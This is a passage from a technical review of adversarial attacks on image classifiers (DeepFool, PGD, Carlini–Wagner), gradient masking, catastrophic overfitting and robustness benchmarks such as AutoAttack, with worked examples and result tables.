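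The label has still not changed. This f curves upwards, so each tangent reaches zero slightly before f does, and every point stays outside the circle. Enlarging the perturbation by 2% moves the point to (0.980, 0), inside the circle. But the printed algorithm enlarges the perturbation only after the label has changed, so in exact arithmetic it would never finish here. A program should instead test the label with the enlarged perturbation.

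### Why the path can be too long

The circle is an easy case because the gradient points at the nearest part of the boundary at every step. In general, each step takes the shortest route from the current point to a flat approximation of the boundary. Together, the steps may not give the attacker the shortest route from the original input to the real boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy and say it may miss the smallest perturbation, though they believe it comes close.

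When the decision boundary is curved, DeepFool can return a larger perturbation than necessary. Suppose the boundary is the parabola f(x) = 0, where f(x) = x₂ − x₁². At the starting point (0.5, 1), f is 0.75 and its gradient is (−1, 1). DeepFool moves to (0.875, 0.625), where f is about −0.14, and stops because the label has changed. This perturbation has length 0.530, but the nearest point on the parabola is only 0.442 away. The perturbation is therefore 20% longer than necessary, even before the final enlargement.

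Most of the excess length comes from overshooting the boundary. If the attacker keeps the same direction but stops where f is zero, the length falls to 0.457. The remaining 3% excess comes from the direction, which was right for the tangent plane at the starting point but not for the curved boundary.

DeepFool can also miss the nearest point on the boundary without overshooting. From (0, 1) it moves straight down to (0, 0), which is on the parabola at a distance of 1 from the starting point. The nearest points on the parabola are to the left and right, at a distance of 0.866.

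### The ℓ∞ version

For an ℓ∞ attacker, DeepFool changes the norm in step 2 and the direction in step 3, just as the SVM attack does:

d_k = (g_y(z) − g_k(z)) / ‖v_k‖₁, followed by a move of d_l · sign(v_l)

Each step resembles a fast gradient sign step, but it uses the difference between two class scores instead of the loss, and the algorithm computes the step size for each image.

In the parabola example, the ℓ∞ version takes the same step from (0.5, 1), because the two entries of the gradient have the same size. The step has ℓ∞ size 0.375, while the smallest successful step has size 0.323. Its direction is the best possible under ℓ∞, so the whole 16% excess is overshoot.

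### The 2015 measurements

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks. They trained a small fully connected network and LeNet, an early convolutional design, on MNIST, and another LeNet and a Network in Network (NIN) on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they used the pre-trained CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. They divided the ℓ2 length of each perturbation by that of the image and averaged the results.

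They compared DeepFool with FGS and with the attack of Szegedy and co-authors, which uses an optimiser called L-BFGS to solve a series of penalised problems:

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS attack | FGS | FGS ÷ DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 3.5 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 | 4 |
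| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 | 13 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 | 25 |

DeepFool's perturbations were a little smaller than those of the L-BFGS attack, and it found them much faster. For one digit on LeNet it took 110 milliseconds, compared with more than 4 seconds for L-BFGS and 20 milliseconds for FGS. (The paper also says that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to fool the ImageNet networks. Its own averages are closer to one 370th and one 530th.)

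The comparison with FGS is less straightforward because FGS limits the ℓ∞ norm of its perturbations, so they are bound to look large in ℓ2. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and measured both attacks in ℓ∞, the averages on the MNIST LeNet were 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for FGS, a ratio of 2.6 instead of the 5 found in ℓ2. The ratios on the other three small networks were between 1.9 and 3. They gave no ℓ∞ figures for ImageNet, where the ℓ2 gap was largest.

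Much of the remaining difference may come from how the perturbation budget was set. DeepFool stops as soon as an image changes its label, but FGS used one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled 90% of them, so easy images received as large a perturbation as hard ones. This rule would inflate the average perturbation of even a perfect attack. If the images' true distances to the boundary were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, their average would be 0.1, but fooling 90% of the images with a single budget would take 0.18. If the distances followed an exponential distribution, with many images near the boundary and a few far from it, the single budget would be 2.3 times the average distance.

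*AttackBench* removed this handicap by searching for the smallest successful ε separately for each image. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one of each, and then narrows the gap. The benchmark scores an attack from 0 to 100 by how close it comes to the smallest perturbation that any of its attacks found. On five CIFAR-10 networks, the average scores were as follows:

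| Attack | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step with a search for ε | 37.9 | 62.9 |
| DeepFool | 40.6 | 46.8 |
| Best single attack | 92.9 | 97.6 |

When ε was chosen separately for each image, FGS beat DeepFool in ℓ∞ with fewer passes through the network. In ℓ2, the fast gradient attack was only slightly behind DeepFool. Four of the five networks had some defence, so these results don't show that the 2015 ranking would reverse on the 2015 networks. But the ranking depends on the budget rule and the choice of networks, and DeepFool was far from the best attack in both norms.

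### Fine-tuning on the two kinds of example

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also continued training their four smaller networks for five epochs (passes through the training set), using only attacked images. The test errors on clean images were:

| Network | Before | After DeepFool examples | After FGS examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
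| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Training on DeepFool examples made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust, while training on FGS examples sometimes made networks less robust. Five more epochs on clean images did not change their robustness. The robustness measurements also used DeepFool, so the improvement might be smaller under another attack.

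The DeepFool paper suggests that fine-tuning on FGS examples lowers robustness because the perturbations are too large. A heavily altered 1 may look like a 7, and a network that learns to call it a 1 is learning something false. The paper tests this explanation by doubling and tripling DeepFool's perturbations before fine-tuning, which made the networks less robust.

Goodfellow and colleagues had found the opposite effect, with FGS training lowering their test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and point out that they only fine-tuned their networks, whereas Goodfellow's group changed the training objective.

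If the fine-tuning used the same ε as the comparison of attacks, perturbation size alone can't explain the disagreement, because that ε was about 0.26 for LeNet and Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25. A more likely cause is that they gave clean images half the weight in their objective and generated new attacked images throughout training, while the fine-tuned networks saw only attacked images.

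In another experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned NIN on FGS examples at a much lower learning rate and tracked its robustness with both FGS and DeepFool. FGS overstated the improvement and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) avoids relying on the quality of an attack by constructing provably minimal perturbations, and uses them to prove that adversarial retraining increased the distortion an attacker needs.

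### Tracking the boundary during training

Because DeepFool is fast, researchers have used it to estimate thousands of distances to the decision boundary. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated these distances after every epoch of training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even while test error was still improving. Adversarial training greatly reduced the decline. The pattern was the same in ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

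DeepFool gives only an upper bound on each distance, so a falling average could partly reflect tighter bounds. The choice of scores may also be a problem, because Mickisch and colleagues define the classifier's outputs as softmax probabilities and describe DeepFool as linearising those. The labels are the same as with the scores before softmax, but DeepFool takes different steps.

Take two classes with linear scores, and let s be the lead of the predicted class. The true distance is s/‖v‖₂, where v is the difference between the weight vectors. The difference between the two probabilities is tanh(s/2), and its gradient has length ½‖v‖₂/cosh²(s/2). DeepFool's first step on the probabilities is the first quantity divided by the second, which simplifies to

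sinh(s)/‖v‖₂

For a classifier that is 99% sure, s is about 4.6 and sinh(s) is about 49.5, so the step is nearly 11 times too long. DeepFool then stops because the label has changed. If Mickisch and colleagues' program worked this way, growing confidence would have raised their estimates over training. Their estimates fell, so this error would not explain their result.

### Correcting the overshoot and the direction

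Brau and colleagues keep the gradient direction from the original input and search along it for the first point on the boundary. This removes the overshoot but not the error in direction. In the parabola example, their method gives the perturbation of length 0.457.

They also prove that the error in the estimated distance is bounded when the input is close enough to a sufficiently regular boundary. The estimate then gives a lower limit on the size of any successful perturbation, which an ordinary attack cannot provide. They estimated the required closeness from experiments, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Strong attacks found no perturbations below these limits.

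The smallest perturbation ends on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested whether DeepFool's perturbations do the same. The perturbations still fooled a CIFAR-10 network after shrinking by almost 10%. To check the angle, they computed the cosine between each perturbation and the gradient at its end, which should be 1. The average was 0.89 for a small LeNet but 0.14 for the much deeper ResNet-18, which corresponds to an angle of 82° between the perturbation and the gradient.

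SuperDeepFool adds a correction step to DeepFool. Once DeepFool has crossed the boundary, SuperDeepFool computes the gradient difference v at that point and keeps only the component of the total perturbation along v. If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the label, DeepFool continues from the new point, and SuperDeepFool repeats the correction.

On the parabola from (0.5, 1), the methods compare as follows, without any final enlargement:

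| Method | ℓ2 length | Excess over the true distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.530 | 20% |
| Search along the first gradient | 0.457 | 3% |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.512 | 16% |
| SuperDeepFool, then a search back to the boundary | 0.442 | under 0.1% |

The correction makes the direction almost exactly right here, but the printed algorithm stops beyond the boundary, so it also needs the search. From (0, 1), the correction changes nothing because DeepFool's perturbation already meets the parabola at a right angle, even though it is 15% too long. The smallest perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, but longer ones can too.

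Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also prove that DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary if the starting point is within (ζ/β)² of it, where ζ is the smallest gradient length nearby and β is a bound on how fast the gradient changes. As printed, this condition can't be right, because it depends on the units. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies the distance to the boundary by 255 and the allowed distance by 255², while DeepFool's path stays the same.

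### Results against later attacks

Other minimum-norm attacks of this period rely less on the linear picture. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) takes gradient steps on a sphere around the original input, shrinking the sphere after a success and enlarging it after a failure. Fast minimum-norm (FMN) extends the idea to other norms. ALMA turns the misclassification condition into a penalty and adjusts its weight along the way. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report these median ℓ2 perturbations, with the number of gradient computations in brackets:

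| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | ALMA | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) | 0.10 (100) | 0.11 (100) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) | 0.85 (100) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| Robust network, MNIST | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) | 1.26 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) |

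On these networks, DeepFool's perturbations were 1.7 to 3.9 times as long as SuperDeepFool's, so they were not close to minimal, contrary to earlier belief. On the MNIST network, ALMA found smaller perturbations than SuperDeepFool but needed about twenty times as much computation. FMN's median perturbation there was also smaller, but FMN fooled the network on only 89% of the images. The gradient counts for ImageNet are too low to include a separate gradient for each of the 1,000 classes, so the program must have considered fewer rival classes or counted several gradients as one.

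They also repeated the fine-tuning experiment with the new attack, on a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10. SuperDeepFool needed a median perturbation of 1.01 to fool this network, compared with 0.73 for an earlier network trained on DDN examples. Under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, the advantage at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was only 0.6 percentage points, so a large gain in median distance can coincide with a small gain at a particular budget.

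In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) leave DeepFool out of their pool of ℓ2 attacks, which includes DDN, FMN and ALMA. They combine several minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. They chose the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, using the same kind of score as *AttackBench*. With 4,000 passes per image, the ℓ2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks. The ℓ∞ combination did so on 10, with 12,000 passes per image.

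Many of the differences in ℓ∞ were well under one percentage point. Scionis and colleagues also had to interpolate AutoAttack's results linearly between ten budgets, which could matter for gaps that small. The scores measure closeness to the best perturbation in the study's own pool, so even a score of 100 would not prove that an attack had found the true minimum.

A minimum-norm version of the iterative attack APGD uses DeepFool's central calculation to set its first search radius. It divides the difference in score by the dual norm of the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary. The attack then enlarges or shrinks the radius as it runs, so an error in the linear estimate no longer determines the final result.

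## Projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack

DeepFool repeats its linear step until the label changes. An attacker with a fixed budget can also take many small steps instead of one large one, which Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 to be much more effective against networks trained on single-step attacks. Inception v3, trained on images perturbed by a single sign step towards the least likely class, classified 74.5% of photographs correctly under the same attack at ε = 8 grey levels. A network trained in the same way classified only 3.0% correctly when the attack took ten steps of one grey level each, keeping every pixel within 8 grey levels of its original value. An ordinarily trained network scored 1.8%, so the training gave almost no protection against repeated steps.

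### Repeated steps within a budget

The standard form of the repeated attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. PGD alternates between a gradient step and a projection, which returns the perturbation to the nearest allowed point if the step has taken it outside the budget. With g for the gradient of the loss at the current point x + δ, the two operations are:

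| Norm | Step | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | add α · sign(g) to δ | limit each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε |
| ℓ2 | add α · g/‖g‖₂ to δ | if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ |

Projected gradient descent takes FGS or FG steps with a small step size α in place of ε. Suppose ε = 1 and a step has taken δ to (1.2, 0.5). The ℓ∞ projection reduces the first entry to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the perturbation changes direction. The ℓ2 projection shortens the vector from length 1.3 to 1, giving (0.92, 0.38), and keeps its direction. For images, the attacker also clips the pixels to their legal range.

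(Mądry and colleagues print only the ℓ∞ form, and their formula takes the gradient at the original x. Read literally, it would repeat the same step over and over. The method needs the gradient at the current point.)

With two classes and a linear score, the direction of the gradient never changes, so PGD ends at the same point as the single step. Repeated steps can help when the score curves or when there are several rival classes, but they don't always. In the earlier softmax example, the input was (0, 0) and the scores were 0 for class 1, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 for class 2 and −x₂ − 0.6 for class 3. At ε = 0.55, raising both features by 0.55 changes the label, but FGS moves to (0.55, −0.55) and fails. PGD from (0, 0) ends in the same corner because the signs of the gradient stay the same along the way. That corner is a local maximum with a loss of 0.74, lower than the loss of 0.93 at (0.55, 0.55).

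A random starting point can avoid this trap. In the example, the gradient's second entry is positive wherever 2x₁ + 3x₂ is above about 0.71, a region that covers 29% of the allowed square. From any point in this region, small steps lead to (0.55, 0.55) and the attack succeeds. An attacker who tries ten random starts and keeps the best result has about a 97% chance of success.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters on real networks by running PGD from 100,000 random points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart, in directions nearly perpendicular to one another, but with very similar losses. Some of the successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction in which the first-order approximation predicts a lower loss. They conjectured from the similar losses that no attack that relies only on gradients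 would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss could still exist.

They also trained networks on PGD examples and attacked them in several ways. The table gives the accuracy of these networks:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGS | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
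| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

On CIFAR-10, a test with FGS alone would have overstated the network's accuracy by 10 percentage points. On MNIST, part of the gain from longer runs may arise because forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the allowed range is 0.6 wide. A pixel that starts near one end therefore can't reach the other in forty steps.

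### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The attack's objective matters as well as the number of steps. At ε = 8, the ordinary network still classified 26.4% of photographs correctly when Kurakin and colleagues repeatedly stepped away from the true class, but only 1.8% when they stepped towards the least likely class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared such objectives systematically and built a minimum-norm attack from the best one.

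Their attack looks for the smallest δ that makes the network choose a target class t. They replace the condition "the label is t" with a penalty on score differences:

f(x + δ) = max( highest score among the other classes − score of t, −κ )

The scores are those before softmax, and κ is a confidence parameter, which is 0 in the basic attack. The penalty is then positive while another class is ahead of t and zero once t has caught up. The ℓ2 attack solves

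minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where the constant c sets how much the penalty counts against the distance.

A linear example shows what c does. Suppose the original class leads the target by L, and the lead shrinks by m for each unit of distance. After a move of length t, and before the boundary, the objective is

t² + c(L − mt)

This is lowest at t = cm/2. If c is below 2L/m², that point falls short of the boundary and the attack fails. For any larger c, the minimum is exactly on the boundary, because the penalty stops falling there while the distance term keeps rising. In the earlier example with f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and x = (2, 1), both L and m are 5, so c must be at least 0.4. With c = 0.2, the attack stops halfway to the boundary.

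In this linear case, any c above the threshold gives the same minimum. On a real network, a large c makes the first steps of gradient descent reduce the penalty as fast as possible regardless of distance, and the search may never reach a short perturbation. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

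Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on MNIST with randomly chosen targets. The score difference and cross-entropy both always succeeded, but the average ℓ2 perturbation was 3.47 for the score difference and 4.35 for cross-entropy. Three penalties that used softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the gradient of a probability, which is tiny near the original image and far larger near the boundary, so no single c works along the whole path.

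They apply this explanation to cross-entropy as well, where it is less convincing. The gradient of −ln p_t doesn't vanish when the network is sure of another class, which fits the fact that cross-entropy never failed. (The paper also prints the cross-entropy penalty with its sign reversed, which would push the image away from the target.)

To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes the altered image as

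x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimises over w, which can take any value. A perfectly black pixel would need w to be minus infinity, so the program stretches the scale very slightly. This device turned out not to be essential. Clipping the pixels after every step, as PGD does, gave an average perturbation of 3.41, compared with 3.47 for the change of variables. Putting the clipping inside the penalty was worse, at 4.11, because a pixel pushed past its limit has no gradient to bring it back.

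The confidence parameter κ makes the attack continue until the target class's logit exceeds all others by at least κ. In the linear case this takes a distance of (L + κ)/m, so setting κ = 5 in the example doubles the perturbation from 1 to 2. An attacker who can see the classifier and wants the smallest change sets κ to 0. A larger κ helps when the attacker makes examples on one network to fool another.

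The ℓ∞ version needs a different distance term because the gradient of the ℓ∞ norm reduces only the largest change. The next largest can grow meanwhile, so the search alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a limit τ. Whenever all changes are below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and continues.

### Results and cost

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with DeepFool and with single and repeated sign steps, searching for the smallest successful ε for each image. The table shows average perturbations on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, with success rates in brackets where an attack sometimes failed:

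| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ℓ2, easiest target* | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| *ℓ∞, random target* | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Repeated sign steps | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| Single sign step | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

Carlini and Wagner's attack was clearly better in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, most of the improvement over FGS came from repeating the sign step, and the more elaborate optimisation added less. Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer examples in every setting, but in their own results for the easiest target on CIFAR-10, repeated sign steps needed an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.0078 and their attack needed 0.0092.

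The Carlini–Wagner attack requires a lot of computation. In their comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target. They describe their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks as typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none took more than a few minutes per image. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the attack as stronger and more computationally demanding than FGS, and as a common benchmark for defences.

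The Carlini–Wagner attack's best-known success was against defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender divides the network's scores by a constant, usually 100, before softmax during training, then removes the division. The trained network's scores are then roughly 100 times larger than usual, so its gradients round to zero. The zero gradients stopped DeepFool and the L-BFGS attack, but the adversarial examples still existed.

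The Carlini–Wagner attack works directly on the scores and succeeded on every image. With random targets, distillation raised the average ℓ2 perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, which is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. FGS still failed after they divided the scores by 100 again, and they could not explain why.

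### How close the attack comes to the true minimum

The smallest perturbation can be computed exactly on a very small network. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* does this with Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. The search starts from the Carlini–Wagner perturbation and locates the minimum to within 0.001.

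The test network had three hidden layers of 24 units and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. A second version had the same design and PGD training. The researchers used ten images and all nine wrong classes for each, which gives 90 cases per row, but many searches ran out of time. These are the averages for the finished ones:

| Training | Norm | Cases finished | Carlini–Wagner | True minimum | Average gap |
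|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| PGD | ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| PGD | ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the gaps of individual cases, so it can't be calculated from the two columns before it. There are no ℓ2 figures because Reluplex works with linear constraints, and the ℓ2 norm contains squares.

In many cases, the gap was well above average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% smaller than the best perturbation the attack had found. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and random restarts did not help much. Starting with a small step toward the true minimum did help, but an attacker doesn't know which direction that is. The large misses also tended to occur on the same images. On the PGD-trained network, the true minima for one image of a 9 were between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's results.

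*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* presents the small average gap as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that gradient attacks perform about equally well. But the failed restarts are evidence against it, because they show that many random starts can miss a better solution. The similar losses that Mądry and colleagues saw across 100,000 starts are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

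The finished cases were probably also easier. For the ordinary network, the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation was 0.042 in the 38 finished ℓ∞ cases and 0.063 in all 90. Nobody knows the true gap in the other 52.

Such errors may affect comparisons between networks less than they affect absolute distances. In the 35 ℓ∞ cases that finished on both networks, PGD training raised the true minimum distance by a factor of 4.2. The distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Exact search has since become faster, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), but the original method does not scale to large networks.

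### Label leaking and gradient masking

A single-step attack usually does less damage than a repeated one, and a network's measured accuracy can be higher under it than with no attack. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested Inception v3 with FGS, the network classified 76.6% of clean photographs correctly and 88.7% of attacked ones at ε = 8.

FGS uses the true label to compute the gradient, and its single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. A network that has seen many such changes can learn to read the label off the perturbation, which "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" calls label leaking. In the paper's tests, the effect disappeared with repeated steps, or with a single step towards the least likely class, which doesn't need the true label. The paper therefore advises against testing with FGS in its usual form and suggests replacing the true label with the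 network's own prediction.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation because it reports the same effect without using true labels. Its simpler explanation is that after a network trains on single-step attacks, the gradient at the image can point in a direction where the loss soon starts to fall, so the attack helps the network.

Here is a one-dimensional loss with this property, for perturbations t between −0.5 and 0.5:

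J(t) = 0.2 + 0.01t − t³

The slope at t = 0 is slightly positive, so a single step goes to t = 0.5, where the loss falls from 0.2 to 0.08. The highest loss, 0.32, is at the opposite end. Small repeated steps from t = 0 also fail to reach it because they stop at a small local maximum near t = 0.06. From a random start, small steps reach the highest loss about 44% of the time.

A gradient that hides the harmful directions in this way is an example of gradient masking. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found it in the network that Kurakin's group had trained on single steps. They devised an attack that spends half the budget on a random step and only then follows the gradient. These are the error rates on ImageNet at a budget of 16 grey levels:

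| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random half-step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The trained network looks almost immune in the second row and quite fragile in the fourth. An attacker who has never seen its parameters does more damage than one who follows its gradient for a single step. A random first step also works better than a gradient step, so following the gradient at the original image is worse than having no information. A flat loss there doesn't explain this, because the trained network's gradients were longer on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10).

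Tramèr and colleagues explain why training leads to this result. A network can satisfy the training objective, a low loss on single-step examples, equally well by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface near the training images so that the single step no longer finds the harmful perturbations.

Ensemble adversarial training adds examples made on other, fixed networks, so training can't degrade the gradients used to make them. For Inception v3, this lowered the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. It didn't protect the network from an attacker who knows its parameters and either starts with a random step or takes many gradient steps.

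### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD training avoids much of this problem, but it is slow, because every training image needs several gradients instead of one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, therefore returned to FGS training and looked for the reason it had failed. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

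| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGS from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGS from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGS from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGS from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Catastrophic overfitting is a complete failure in which the network resists the attack it trained on but has no resistance to a stronger one. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that this happens suddenly. Around the 13th pass through the CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy under FGS jumps and accuracy under ten-step PGD collapses. The same happens when the training attack is a single step of the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool, so the problem isn't specific to FGS.

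Wong and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to a narrow set of perturbations. FGS moves every pixel by exactly ε when it starts from the original image. A step of 2ε from a random start, followed by clipping, also leaves every pixel at one of its two limits, and this version collapsed too. About half of the pixels end between the limits after a step of ε from a random start, and about three eighths do after a step of 1.25ε. This is consistent with the results in the table but doesn't prove the explanation.

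Their claim that fast training is as effective as PGD training holds against the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for a different network under a weaker test. But the best fast version was 4.6 percentage points behind the paper's own PGD-trained network, though it trained in 12 minutes instead of 69.

Random starts also proved less reliable than they first seemed. Tramèr and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on examples from their attack with a random first step. It correctly classified over 90% of those examples but only 18.0% of examples made with 20-step PGD. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) then found that FGS training with random starts is prone to catastrophic overfitting, as is "free" training, which reuses one gradient to update both the image and the network. Stopping training before this overfitting occurs leaves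 the network less robust than it could have been.

GradAlign, a penalty proposed in 2020, aligns the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a nearby point. It addresses the cause that *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes, in which the gradient stops being a useful direction for finding adversarial examples. GradAlign prevented the collapse and narrowed the gap to PGD training, but it slows training because it requires differentiating the gradient itself.

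Later work looked for remedies that need less computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that aligning the scores instead of the gradients worked better in half the training time, and that adding noise to the images could replace the alignment altogether. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several more methods. One learns where to start the step, another starts from perturbations found in earlier passes, and a third uses stronger perturbations and omits the projection. The paper also says that existing methods don't adequately explain why the collapse happens.

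Catastrophic overfitting remained enough of an open problem that *SORA* (2026), which proposes another fast training method, included plain FGS training as a baseline for showing whether a method overcomes it. Single-step training is therefore still used to save computation, but a single-step attack is not an adequate test of the resulting model.

### How researchers measure robustness now

Even many steps of PGD can flatter a network. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) tests its own defence for gradient masking with five checks that Athalye and co-authors had proposed in 2018:

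- Repeated steps should do more damage than one. Accuracy was 76.81% under one step and 44.83% under 40.
- An attacker who knows the parameters should do better than one who doesn't. Examples made on another network left accuracy at 70.13%.
- An attack with a very large budget should always succeed. It did.
- Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where PGD fails. In 100,000 random points per image, it found none.
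- A larger budget should do more damage. Raising ε from 8/255 to 64/255 lowered accuracy from 44.83% to 8.12%.

The defence passed all five checks, but AutoAttack, the fixed sequence of four attacks, reduced its accuracy to 39.43%, 5.4 points lower than 40-step PGD did. The checks can detect a badly misleading gradient, but they can't establish that an attack is close to the best possible one.

AutoAttack has become the usual test at a fixed perturbation budget. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, a minimum-norm attack, and a random search that uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks separately for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ by their accuracy against AutoAttack. Because the procedure is fixed, researchers can't make a defence look stronger by choosing too few steps or a poor step size.

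AttackBench ranks attacks rather than defences. Even the best single attacks on CIFAR-10 scored below perfect because they sometimes missed a smaller perturbation that another attack found. It therefore helps to run several attacks on each image and keep the smallest successful perturbation, as the 2026 combinations of minimum-norm attacks do.

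## Linear SVMs and neural networks attacked on the same data

In 2017, Bhagoji and colleagues attacked a linear SVM and a sigmoid neural network on the same MNIST digits and measured the perturbations in ℓ2. They were mainly testing a defence, but also ran the attacks without it. On clean test images, the SVM's accuracy was 91.5%, and the network's was 97.71% according to the paper's text and 97.47% according to one of its tables.

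An attack counted as a success only if the classifier had labelled the clean image correctly and then mislabelled the altered one. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack fooled, so the SVM's higher error rate on clean images does not count against it. The undefended classifiers gave these results:

| Classifier | Attack | Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
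| Linear SVM | Optimal, ℓ2 | 0.16 | 50% |
| Linear SVM | Optimal, ℓ2 | 0.3 | 86.6% |
| Linear SVM | Optimal, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 99.0% |
| Network | Fast gradient, ℓ2 | 1.0 | 41.4% |
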